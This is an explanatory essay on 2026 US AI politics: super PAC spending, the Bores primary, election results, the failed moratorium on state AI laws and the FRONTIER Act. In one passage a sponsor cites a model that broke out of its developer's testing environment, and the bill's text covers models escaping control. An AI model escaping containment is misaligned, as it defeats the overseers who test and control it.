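| Tomorrow Together | Democratic party donors | Not stated | $4 million announced |

### Why "industry money against public concern" is too simple

The pro-safety committees together spent more than the Leading the Future network, though the gap was probably smaller than the one between Gage's totals of $44.4 million and $27.9 million. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, which uses filings through November 11, counts $27.9 million spent for candidates Leading the Future liked and another $8.2 million against Bores. Gage's lower total seems to leave out the $8.2 million, because Hashim and Irwin had already counted $28.4 million in mid-October with that money included, and a later total that also included it would be at least as high. If the network really spent $36 million, the pro-safety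 lead was about $8 million, half the $16.5 million gap between Gage's totals.

The pro-safety side's lead also depends on which committees are counted. Leading the Future's network outspent Public First's by about $9 million. The pro-safety side came out ahead because of spending by Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together and smaller allies, one of which received money from Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple. Both sides' totals include only spending on candidates in federal races, so they leave out most of Meta's money and everything the nonprofits spent on policy advertisements.

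Still, safety advocates also had wealthy backers in the industry, and much of the contest was between two groups of people who make money from AI. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employees together gave more than $2 million to Public First's bipartisan committee, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, and Dario Amodei gave $1 million. As in the lobbying fights that Baumgartner and colleagues studied, heavy spending by one side led the other to spend heavily too.

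The two networks' demands also overlap. Both support some protections for children, and Carson told CNBC that federal preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive law. In October, Leading the Future spent $200,000 to support Nathaniel Moran, a Republican co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Leading the Future and Public First disagree mainly over how strong a federal law has to be before it can replace state laws.

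### Whether Anthropic is paying for its own advantage

The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats Anthropic as part of the problem. It counts Anthropic's donations with those of OpenAI's leaders and Andreessen Horowitz in a total of more than $180 million from what it calls "Big AI." The Center objects to a small group of very rich donors dominating the debate over how to regulate them, whichever rules those donors prefer.

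Citation Needed mentions other critics who suspect that Anthropic's preferred policies would help its business. A company that already employs large safety teams can meet testing rules more cheaply than a competitor that has to build such teams. Tighter controls on chip exports, which Anthropic also supports, would hold back its Chinese rivals. A reputation for safety also helps sell models to cautious customers.

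Anthropic (2026) anticipated the charge when it announced its first $20 million in February. It said that effective rules would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models, which would exempt small companies. When it announced its second $20 million in July, Anthropic (2026) went further, saying that governments should eventually have a way to slow or block dangerous models.

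The exemption answers the objection well for a small startup, but less well for a company about to build its first frontier model, which would face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor. The proposal to let governments block models is harder to explain as self-interest, because Anthropic had lost the use of its two best models for almost three weeks in June under such a power. Its support for export controls is consistent with both self-interest and concern about safety, and probably nobody outside the company can separate the two motives.

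Anthropic also says that Public First Action may use its $40 million only for public education and policy, not to influence any election. This is consistent with the accounts, since the nonprofit had raised at least $60 million from other donors by the end of June, far more than it gave its super PACs. But Anthropic can still influence campaigns indirectly, because the money it gives for education frees other donors' money for elections. Anthropic also has an ordinary corporate committee, AnthroPAC, to which employees can each give up to $5,000 a year for donations to candidates in both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

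A law that requires outside testing could reduce risk even if its main sponsor profits from it, so a mixed motive is a reason to read the details closely, especially who must comply and who chooses the testers, rather than to reject the law. Depending on Anthropic's money is a more practical worry for safety advocates, because the company can stop giving when its interests change. Those who want a pause, or stricter limits than Anthropic would accept, also can't expect it to fund their campaign.

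## What the 2026 elections show about money and public concern

Leading the Future's method depends on making an example of someone, and in 2026 it chose Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman running for Congress. That made the June primary in New York's 12th district the main test of whether the AI industry can use its money to punish a politician for regulating it.

### The fight over Alex Bores

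The district covers midtown and upper Manhattan and is one of the most Democratic in the country, so the winner of the June 23 Democratic primary to succeed the retiring Jerry Nadler was almost certain to go to Congress. Bores, a former computer engineer, had led the work on New York's RAISE Act. Newsday (2026) reported that Leading the Future still held his original, stricter bill against him and called his views extreme.

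Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reports that by February 19 Leading the Future had already spent $1.1 million against Bores, while Public First's Democratic committee was just spending its first $450,000 to support him. Chris Larsen, the cryptocurrency billionaire, later pledged about $3.5 million to help him, and told reporters he got involved because of threats to make examples of candidates who wanted regulation.

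But the help also let rivals describe Bores as a pawn. Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family who was also running, told Bores in effect that he was caught in a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, won with about 39% of the vote to 35% for Bores. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. On election night he said he would not take his cues from either company. He then promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores, according to Rogelberg (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. "We win either way," Brad Carson of Public First had told Newsday before the vote.

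Published figures differ, mostly because they cover different spending. The reported total for attacks on Bores rose from $7.6 million before the vote to about $8.2 million in the final filings. Figures for spending in support of him are harder to reconcile. Rogelberg gives $19 million for all the pro-safety super PACs together, while Stan gives about $15 million for Public First alone. Sledge counted $21.3 million from the Leading the Future and Public First networks, for and against Bores. Subtracting the $8.2 million spent on attacks leaves about $13 million from Public First.

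The $13 million figure is probably more accurate than $15 million. Citation Needed's *Networks* recorded $15.6 million of Public First spending in support of all Democrats by July, including $1.6 million for Representative Valerie Foushee in North Carolina, which leaves at most $14 million for Bores. Larsen's money and smaller committees, such as one funded by employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street, would account for most of the gap between $13 million and $19 million. Totals above $20 million presumably include more committees or later filings.

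These figures exclude the $10 million that Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, contributed in support of Lasher. Adding it to the $8.2 million in attacks brings the total against Bores to about $18 million, compared with $19 million for him. It is therefore misleading to say that the side with far more money lost, although Bloomberg's contribution had no obvious connection to AI.

### Why Bores lost

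Bores warned during the campaign that the attacks would deter other legislators from regulating AI. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who founded a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that deterrence was part of the purpose. Bores lost, and cautious legislators may remember little else about the race.

But Leading the Future spent $8.2 million to keep one supporter of the RAISE Act out of Congress, and another supporter won instead. Asked about the first candidate's defeat, the group's co-founder Josh Vlasto said it would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails." He did not claim credit, as someone trying to frighten legislators normally would.

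Other politicians who regulate AI did well. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah who had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, campaigned against AI super PAC money and won his state Senate race the same week. In November Scott Wiener, who wrote the California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, won a seat in Congress. We can't tell from either case how legislators would respond to an attack like the one on Bores, because he was the target of almost all of the $8 million that Leading the Future had spent against Democrats by July.

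Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, argued that the attacks had backfired. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before they began and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. This is plausible, but Bores also had $19 million of outside help. Early polls in an open primary also mostly measure name recognition, and candidates often rise once they start campaigning.

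The attacks clearly attracted money to Bores, since Larsen said so, but there is much less evidence that they attracted voters. The difference hardly matters to Leading the Future, which made its target famous either way. It matters more to safety advocates, because a public backlash might happen again without funding, while somebody would have to raise another $19 million for the next target.

Local politics probably best explains who won. Lasher was the favorite, he had Bloomberg's money, and Governor Kathy Hochul joined him on election night. Both leading candidates supported the RAISE Act, so a voter who cared only about AI safety had little reason to prefer one of them. But Lasher won by only about four points, and Bores would have tied if two in every hundred voters had switched from Lasher to him. In a race that close, the attacks, Bloomberg's money or many other factors could have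 decided the result.

### The November results

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, 42% of it on the Bores race, and far less after June. Shortly before the vote, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats.

The table shows how the main committees' candidates and targets did in November, based on Gage's post-election guide. It leaves out Leading the Future's safe seats.

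| Committee or network | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Supported Darline Graham (South Carolina Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana 1), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina 1) | All lost |
| Public First, Democrats | Supported Manny Rutinel (Colorado 8), Brian Poindexter (Ohio 7), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania 7), Scott Wiener (California 11) | All won |
| Public First, Republicans | Supported Carlos De La Cruz (Texas 35), Rhett Marques (Alabama 2), Scott Singer (Florida 25), Alex Mealer (Texas 9), Pete Ricketts (Nebraska Senate) | Only Ricketts won |
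| Tomorrow Together | Opposed Jon Husted (Ohio Senate), Roger Marshall (Kansas Senate) and four House Republicans | All lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Opposed Husted, Flint, Buckhout, Jay Feely (Arizona 1) and Jimmy Gomez (California 34) | All lost |

Leading the Future spent more on South Carolina than on any other general election race. Estimates of its spending supporting Graham range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline."

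North Carolina was a weaker test than it looks because the two groups spent in different elections. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Leading the Future's $509,000 went to Buckhout's primary in March. Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against her in the general election. Leading the Future also had one success outside its safe seats. In Florida's 25th district, it supported the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, who beat Singer, the Republican supported by Public First.

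The two populist committees opposed ten candidates, all of whom lost. Their total of eleven defeats counts Husted twice because both committees opposed him. Another pro-AI group, Alliance for a Better Future, backed the losing Republicans in four Senate races that White lists, in Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas.

### Two totals for the same election

News reports have put AI super PAC spending at both $72.3 million and $79 million. Gage's lower figure comes from a tracker run by the publication Transformer. The higher figure, which covers 68 House and Senate seats, comes from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by Molly White, who writes the newsletter Citation Needed.

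Both trackers use the same federal filings, but their lists of committees may differ. Transformer's *About This Tracker* describes a curated list of committees with known ties to the AI industry, while White decides separately which committees count as AI and which as cryptocurrency.

Most of the gap probably comes from the $8.2 million spent against Bores, which Gage's total seems to leave out. Adding it gives $80.5 million, close to White's figure. Trackers list spending for and against candidates separately, so it is easy to miss one.

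Neither total includes money for state races, such as the $5 million Leading the Future pledged to Byron Donalds in Florida or the $800,000 it spent on Ty Masterson, who won the Republican primary for governor of Kansas, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

### Why win rates mislead

After the election, a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future copied, reported that its candidates had won 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. By White's count in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent backed losing candidates.

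A fund that supported the same 74 favorites and picked its side in the 18 competitive races by tossing a coin would expect to win nine of those races, for a total of 83 out of 92, or 90%. Fairshake won one more race than that. A fund that lost all 18 competitive races could still advertise an 80% success rate.

The AI networks Leading the Future and Public First had each won nearly all of their primary races by July, and Public First's only losing candidate was Bores, according to a CNBC article posted on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. Two networks with opposing aims can both have such records if they mostly support favorites in different races.

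In Texas, for example, Leading the Future's Republican committee spent $747,550 on Chris Gober and $511,025 on another candidate, and both won outright. Texas requires a runoff if nobody gets more than half the vote, so Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* concluded that neither race was ever close. Early advertising might have helped make them lopsided, but we can't tell from the results whether it did.

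Counting only competitive races is better, though the result depends on who decides which races are competitive. White's *Election results* counts those that the Cook Political Report, a nonpartisan forecaster, rates a toss-up or leaning to one party. The ratings date from late October, as Citation Needed's *Elections* explains, and by then months of advertising could already have moved a race from one category to another.

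Tomorrow Together's eleven-for-eleven record also doesn't show that its advertisements changed any results. The committee launched in October, when it was already clear which Republicans were in trouble, so it could have built a perfect record just by choosing targets who were likely to lose.

### A Democratic wave

Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Nine of the ten candidates the populist committees opposed were Republicans, as were Leading the Future's three losing candidates. Groups skeptical of AI spent $9 million attacking Republicans and under $1 million attacking Democrats, according to Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*. Their spending therefore favored the party that was already benefiting from a national swing.

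A clean sweep is not very surprising under those conditions. Suppose each of the nine Republicans had an 85% chance of losing even without AI money. If the races were independent, all nine would lose about 23% of the time. A national wave shifts all the races in the same direction, which makes a sweep more likely than that.

Public First offers the most useful comparison because it supported candidates from both parties who favored stronger safeguards. All four of its Democrats won, while four of its five Republicans lost. If many voters had been rewarding support for AI safety, some of those four Republicans should have won. Party seems to have mattered far more. But some of the losing Republicans might have lost by more without Public First's support, and part of the money had gone to their primaries.

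Sherrod Brown's two Senate races in Ohio support the same conclusion. He lost in 2024 against about $40 million of cryptocurrency money and won in 2026 against more than $64 million. He faced a different opponent each time, but the national mood had changed more.

A wave against Republicans can't explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance had attacked for his support from Leading the Future. His defeat is the one result that fits the committee's claim about toxic AI money better than it fits the wave. But it is only one race, and incumbents lose for many reasons.

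To separate the effect of AI spending from the wave, a researcher could match each targeted Republican with untargeted ones who had the same Cook rating in early summer, similar districts and similar campaign budgets. The estimate would be:

effect = change in targeted candidates' margins − change in similar untargeted candidates' margins

If the targeted Republicans did 9 points worse than in the previous election and the others did 8 points worse, the money accounts for at most about 1 point. Even that is probably too high, since committees look for candidates who are already weakening in ways that ratings don't measure.

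A better test would be an experiment in which a committee randomly assigned a state's media markets to get no advertisement, an advertisement about AI, or an equally expensive one about health care. Comparing the markets with no advertisement to the rest would measure the effect of advertising, and comparing the AI markets with the health care markets would show whether AI is the more effective subject. No AI super PAC has published a test like this from 2026.

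### What advertising can change

Political scientists have run many such experiments on other subjects. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own, comparing voters who received mail, calls, visits or advertisements with voters who did not. The paper's best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero.

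Most of those experiments tested personal contact and mail. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) tested television advertising by showing 49 advertisements, most of them from the 2016 presidential campaign, to about 34,000 people in 59 survey experiments. The average advertisement changed vote choice by less than one percentage point. The effects stayed small regardless of the message, which candidate was attacking, or whether the viewer lived in a battleground state.

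Even if advertisements win support, the effect may not last until the election. In 2006 the campaign of Rick Perry, the governor of Texas, let Alan Gerber and colleagues randomize when and how heavily its early advertisements ran in different media markets. The advertisements strongly increased support for Perry, but most of the increase faded within about a week.

By contrast, John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw (2022) found that television advertising moved votes, and that it moved them much more in races for Congress and state office than in presidential races. They compared neighboring counties that received different amounts of advertising between 2000 and 2018. Their study was not an experiment, but it covered the kind of race that AI super PACs enter. The evidence as a whole suggests that an advertising advantage can decide a close House race but does little in most other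 races.

Kalla and Broockman found one exception that is directly relevant to AI. Campaigns sometimes persuaded voters in general elections when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign worked hard to identify the voters who would object to it. Opposing independent safety standards, which 86% of Americans support, might be such a position. The 2026 campaigns hardly tested this, because most advertisements from the two main networks did not mention AI.

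They also found that campaigns could persuade people in primaries and ballot measures. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, so voters can't choose by party as they normally do, and they often know little about the candidates. Fewer people vote in primaries too, so persuading the same number of voters makes a larger difference.

The cryptocurrency industry's super PACs also did better in primaries than in general elections. Of the $48.5 million they spent in competitive primaries and runoffs, $30.8 million backed winners, but Fairshake lost three of its four competitive general-election races. Better choice of candidates in the primaries could explain some of the difference.

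Foushee's primary in North Carolina shows that persuading a few hundred voters can be enough to decide an election. She led by a little more than 1,000 votes the morning after the vote, and Public First had spent $1.6 million to help her, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). If the advertising won over 550 people who would otherwise have chosen her main opponent, it probably decided the race, at a cost of about $2,900 per person. A committee could not win many elections at that price, but a few wins would be enough to give it a reputation.

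### What voters and legislators can learn from it

The 2026 elections were a poor test of whether public concern about AI could beat industry money, because both sides had money and voters seldom had to choose between positions on AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that the advertisement for Gober came closest to the subject when it mentioned his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China," so Texans who voted for him after seeing it were not expressing a view about testing frontier models.

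There were exceptions. WYSU reported that an early advertisement against Bores attacked state laws like the RAISE Act. In Kansas, Alliance for a Better Future openly promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit. Its candidate, Marshall, lost, but the group had spent only $81,000 and he faced the same wave as every other Republican.

The results are better evidence of how much legislators need to fear the money. White argues that such committees get much of their power in Congress from looking unbeatable, and now look much less so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

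In the earlier model of deterrence, when the fund could afford five attacks, a safety bill needed 150 supporters before it was worthwhile for a legislator to join them. Leading the Future ended the election with a little over $20 million, enough for two attacks, which lowers the number to 60. If legislators also come to believe that an attack reduces their chance of re-election by 10 percentage points rather than 30, the number falls to 20.

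But Leading the Future can refill its fund quickly. Its founding donors can afford to start again, and it has announced that it will continue through 2028. Other legislators can't count on being rescued as Bores nearly was. Public First put about half of its candidate spending into his race, and Kovacevich doubts there will soon be another like it.

Most members of Congress can also learn little about their own risk from the defeats in November. They hold safe seats, so the election they could lose is the primary, where advertising works best and an attack does not help the other party. Leading the Future seriously attacked only one politician, and he lost his primary by about four points.

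## Whether a wide conflict can pass laws as well as block them

Legislators who fear the industry's money less are freer to support a safety bill, but the bill still has to get through Congress. A federal bill normally needs the approval of a House committee, the full House and a Senate committee. In the Senate, most bills then need 60 of 100 votes to end debate before a majority can pass them. The two chambers must agree on one text, and the president must sign it. Opponents can stop the bill by winning at any one of these stages.

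Suppose a safety bill has an 80% chance at each stage, and the stages are independent. Its chance of becoming law is:

0.8^7 = 0.21, or 21%

If a wider conflict raises the chance at each stage to 90%, the bill's overall chance of passing rises to 48%. That more than doubles its chances, but it would still be slightly more likely to fail than to pass. The true odds are better than this because the stages are not independent, and a bill popular enough to pass the House probably has support in the Senate too. But supporters can't make up for a loss at one stage by winning easily at another.

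Blocking a law also requires less agreement than passing one. A governor who wants to protect state powers and a researcher who wants federal licenses for frontier models can both oppose a ban on state AI laws. They would probably be on opposite sides if Congress voted on the licenses.

These obstacles help AI companies when they are content with having no law. But since 2025 many have wanted a federal law that overrides state laws, and the same obstacles make that law harder to pass.

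### The moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to Trump's tax and spending bill. Under the Senate's budget rules the bill needed only a simple majority, and a Republican who disliked the moratorium would have to put Trump's tax cuts at risk to stop it. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted yes, said afterward that she had not known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted no, which would have defeated it.

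So far this resembled what Culpepper calls quiet politics. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) described the moratorium as the top priority of major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. The White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks also supported it.

The budget rules exclude provisions that have no real effect on federal money, so the Senate Commerce Committee attached the moratorium to federal funding. Its June 5 version involved $500 million in new broadband funds, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. PBS reported that states could receive subsidies only if they backed off from regulating AI. This condition solved the procedural problem but gave governors a financial reason to take an interest in the moratorium.

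The dispute grew quickly in the weeks before the Senate vote. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had already written to Congress to oppose the House version, and 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote in June. CNN (2025) also listed technology workers, academics, advocacy groups and state legislators among those alarmed. Child-safety groups wanted to keep state laws on chatbots and sexual deepfakes, and musicians wanted to keep a Tennessee law that protects their voices from imitation. Conservative populists such as Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley saw the measure as a gift to Silicon Valley. Safety advocates wanted states to remain free to regulate frontier models.

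Ted Cruz of Texas, the Commerce Committee chairman, tried to save the moratorium by negotiating with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, by then its most important critic among his fellow Republicans. Their compromise would have cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws, including ones protecting children and country music performers. But the exemptions did not cover laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, so a company could still have challenged a child-safety law in court.

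Blackburn abandoned the deal almost immediately. EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) reports that news of the compromise and of her decision to lead the amendment against it came on the same day. At about 4:30 the next morning, July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Trump signed the rest of the bill three days later.

The 99 to 1 vote exaggerates the opposition. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat voted to remove the moratorium, the amendment needed four Republicans. Blackburn's departure apparently persuaded the moratorium's supporters that they would lose, and Cruz himself then voted to remove it. Party leaders also had little room to fight over AI, because the whole bill passed only 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie, according to Inside Privacy. A few senators probably decided the outcome, and most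 of the others had no reason to go on record supporting a moratorium that was going to fail.

Still, the moratorium passed the House when few people were watching and failed in the Senate after many had joined the dispute, as Schattschneider's rule predicts. Its defeat also left nearly 100 state AI laws in force, by Reason's count, with almost 1,000 more bills pending.

### What safety advocates contributed

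Safety advocates lobbied hard against the moratorium, among them Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group led by Brad Carson. Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposed the moratorium in *The New York Times*, which made it harder for other companies to present the industry as united.

But the senators who mattered most rarely used the advocates' main argument, that a model could escape control or help someone build a weapon. The Markup (2025) reported that the dissenting Republicans cited deepfakes, lost jobs and the loss of states' rights. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who sponsored the amendment with Blackburn, spoke of robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars.

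The governors, the attorneys general and Blackburn would probably have won without the safety groups. We can't be certain, because four Republican votes is a small number and lobbying often leaves no public trace. But the safety advocates gained a lot for a modest share of the effort, because they could keep seeking laws in the states when Congress was not open to them.

The failed compromise exposed a weakness in the bargain. Cruz offered exemptions for children and musicians, the most popular parts of the coalition, but nothing comparable for laws on frontier models. If the exemptions had been broader, Blackburn might have accepted them, and the safety advocates would have had fewer allies against the rest of the moratorium. Their partners had agreed only to reject one provision and had made no promises about outside testing.

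### Preemption by other routes

Supporters of preemption tried again within five months. In November 2025 Trump called for a single federal standard, and House Republican leaders looked for a way to add one to the defense bill, which Congress passes every year. This would have avoided a separate vote on preemption, which was also the purpose of putting it in the budget bill.

Republicans gave up on including the block on state AI laws in the defense bill in early December. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, some Republicans had pushed for compromises that would let states keep laws shielding children or preventing fraud. ARI and similar groups opposed the block. Their priorities ranged from protecting children and fighting crime to "long-term frontier-model risks," so they could talk to a populist Republican about chatbots and to a national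 security Democrat about weapons.

On December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It directed the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered burdensome and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. The order also called for a proposal that Congress could enact. Because the order didn't need a vote in Congress, governors and child-safety groups couldn't block it by persuading senators.

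The side that was losing in public moved to a smaller arena, as Schattschneider would have recognized. But an executive order can't repeal a state law. Government lawyers have to win in court, and a state can choose to keep its law and give up the federal money. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois passed a frontier safety bill in 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. The order may have discouraged other states from trying, but that is harder to observe.

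The White House sent Congress a legislative framework in March 2026. Biometric Update reports that it would let states keep general laws protecting children and consumers, as well as their power over where companies build data centers. It would not let them regulate AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon." Politically, this was a better version of the deal Cruz had offered Blackburn. Parents, consumers and people living near data centers would keep much of what they wanted, while safety advocates would lose the state laws that mattered most to them.

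Blocking is also less secure when the other side can keep trying. If opponents of preemption have an 85% chance of stopping each attempt, they have only a 44% chance of stopping five in a row. Once preemption becomes law, safety advocates would need a new act of Congress to undo it, and the obstacles to passing laws would then work against them.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The best-developed attempt to pass a federal safety law in 2026 was the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on July 23. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's canceled executive order. The bill divides these companies into tiers by revenue and by spending on AI development over the previous three years, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026).

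| Developer | Revenue and AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, and report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million and at least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety plan, hire an independent auditor every year, and report catastrophic risks, including from models used only inside the company |
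| Very large | Over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Also give a licensed outside organization continuing access to judge whether the company controls catastrophic risk well enough |

The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must have contributed by helping someone make a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or other serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. If an outside organization finds that such a catastrophe is imminent, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce.

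The secretary could then stop the company from developing, releasing or using the model, which officials could not do under Biden's order. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable if the secretary makes a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day.

The standard for routine assessments is looser than the emergency powers suggest. The test in the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of each. Suppose an assessor expects a model to produce $500 billion in benefits and sees a 1% chance that it causes $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the model could pass. Many safety advocates would call a 1% chance of that much damage unacceptable whatever the benefits.

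The bill also lets the regulator raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, those models could fall outside the law.

In return for federal oversight, the July bill would take away some of the authority that states kept in 2025. States could no longer impose new requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and verification, or incident reports. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. Laws protecting minors and laws on how people use AI would survive. State attorneys general could request the federal reports and help enforce the penalties, but they could not write stricter rules.

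### Who supported the bill, and where it stands

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act. Their statements in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Obernolte, 2026) show how events and outside advice shaped their support. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited a model that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said researchers and civil society groups had improved the earlier draft. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation a "four-alarm fire" and said the bill was imperfect but could pass.

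Subramanyam was too hopeful about the last part. House leaders referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan recorded no further action by early September. Eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had come up for a vote in the full House by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer, But None Has Reached*). In the Senate that month, Republicans and Democrats could not get a bill past the first step together. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were asking leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Meanwhile, the Senate blocked a bill by the Louisiana Republican John Kennedy that would have required developers to build in a way for people to shut their systems down.

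Safety researchers had reservations about the federal approach from the start. LawAI called Obernolte and Trahan's June draft the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

By December 4 the FRONTIER Act had changed so that, like the other two December bills, it would leave stronger state laws in place. The election is the most likely explanation, since Democrats no longer needed to offer as much to get Republican help. But bills that have not become law expire when the new Congress meets in January, so Trahan will have to reintroduce the act.

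### Whether stronger legislation is now likely

The day after the midterms, Hashim (2026) predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Congress would pass a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027. He expected it to include tough safety standards, mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models, and narrower preemption. He wrote that Democrats might have 56 senators and 261 House members, and that Republicans would be more willing to defy Trump after their party's losses.

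The December bills support part of this forecast, because they show that Democrats are willing to propose approval powers and to leave state laws in place. They are weak evidence of whether such a bill can become law, which depends on how many Republicans support it.

If Democrats have those numbers and all vote together, they need 4 Republicans to reach 60 votes in the Senate and none to pass a bill in the House. If Trump vetoes the bill, they need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, which means 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives when everyone votes. Each Democratic senator who defects raises the number of Republican senators needed by one.

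Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take*). Hashim thought Trump might sign a safety law anyway, because he hates losing and AI companies were toning down their opposition. The September accord that Trump signed also left room for later legislation. But he has repeatedly dismissed mandatory rules, and a president can praise a voluntary accord because it spares him from signing anything stricter.

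Londono (2026) used the same numbers to argue, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (published by the libertarian Cato Institute), that the threat of a veto gives Congress a reason to write light rules aimed at core concerns. He and Hashim both think the election made legislation possible, but they disagree about who will have to compromise, which probably depends on whether enough Republicans would override a veto.

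Democrats could also put safety rules into a bill that Congress must pass, as supporters of preemption tried to do. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, raised this option in Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of* (2026) and thought a crisis might build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition. The defense bill is the obvious candidate. Trump vetoed it in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law protecting internet companies from lawsuits, and Congress overrode him. But many Republicans supported that bill for its military spending, and they could oppose one that included an AI law they disliked.

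The winners also have to choose a bill. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described their disagreement in June over whether to compromise with Republicans or seek sweeping regulation. Two days after the election, Chuck Schumer, who expected to become majority leader, said electricity costs linked to data centers would be among his priorities. On November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to Schumer and his rival for the post, Chris Van Hollen, asking for a plan on the first day. He called for outside evaluation of models and measures against cyber and biological risks (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He also suggested considering a special Senate committee on AI and a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

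The letter is progress for safety advocates. Hickenlooper made their subject one of three priorities for his party, alongside affordability and accountability, and included an idea that few senators would have mentioned in 2023. But it is still only a letter to colleagues, and affordability could easily take up most of the year. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were debating the next day how best to act quickly. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reported on December 4 that they were still preparing to act once they took over.

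Even without Trump's support, Democratic committee chairs can make executives testify under oath and demand records of incidents. Their testimony and the records could widen the conflict again by giving the public new examples of what frontier models have done, and could also give a bill's drafters the evidence they need. Companies would still have no duty to test their models.

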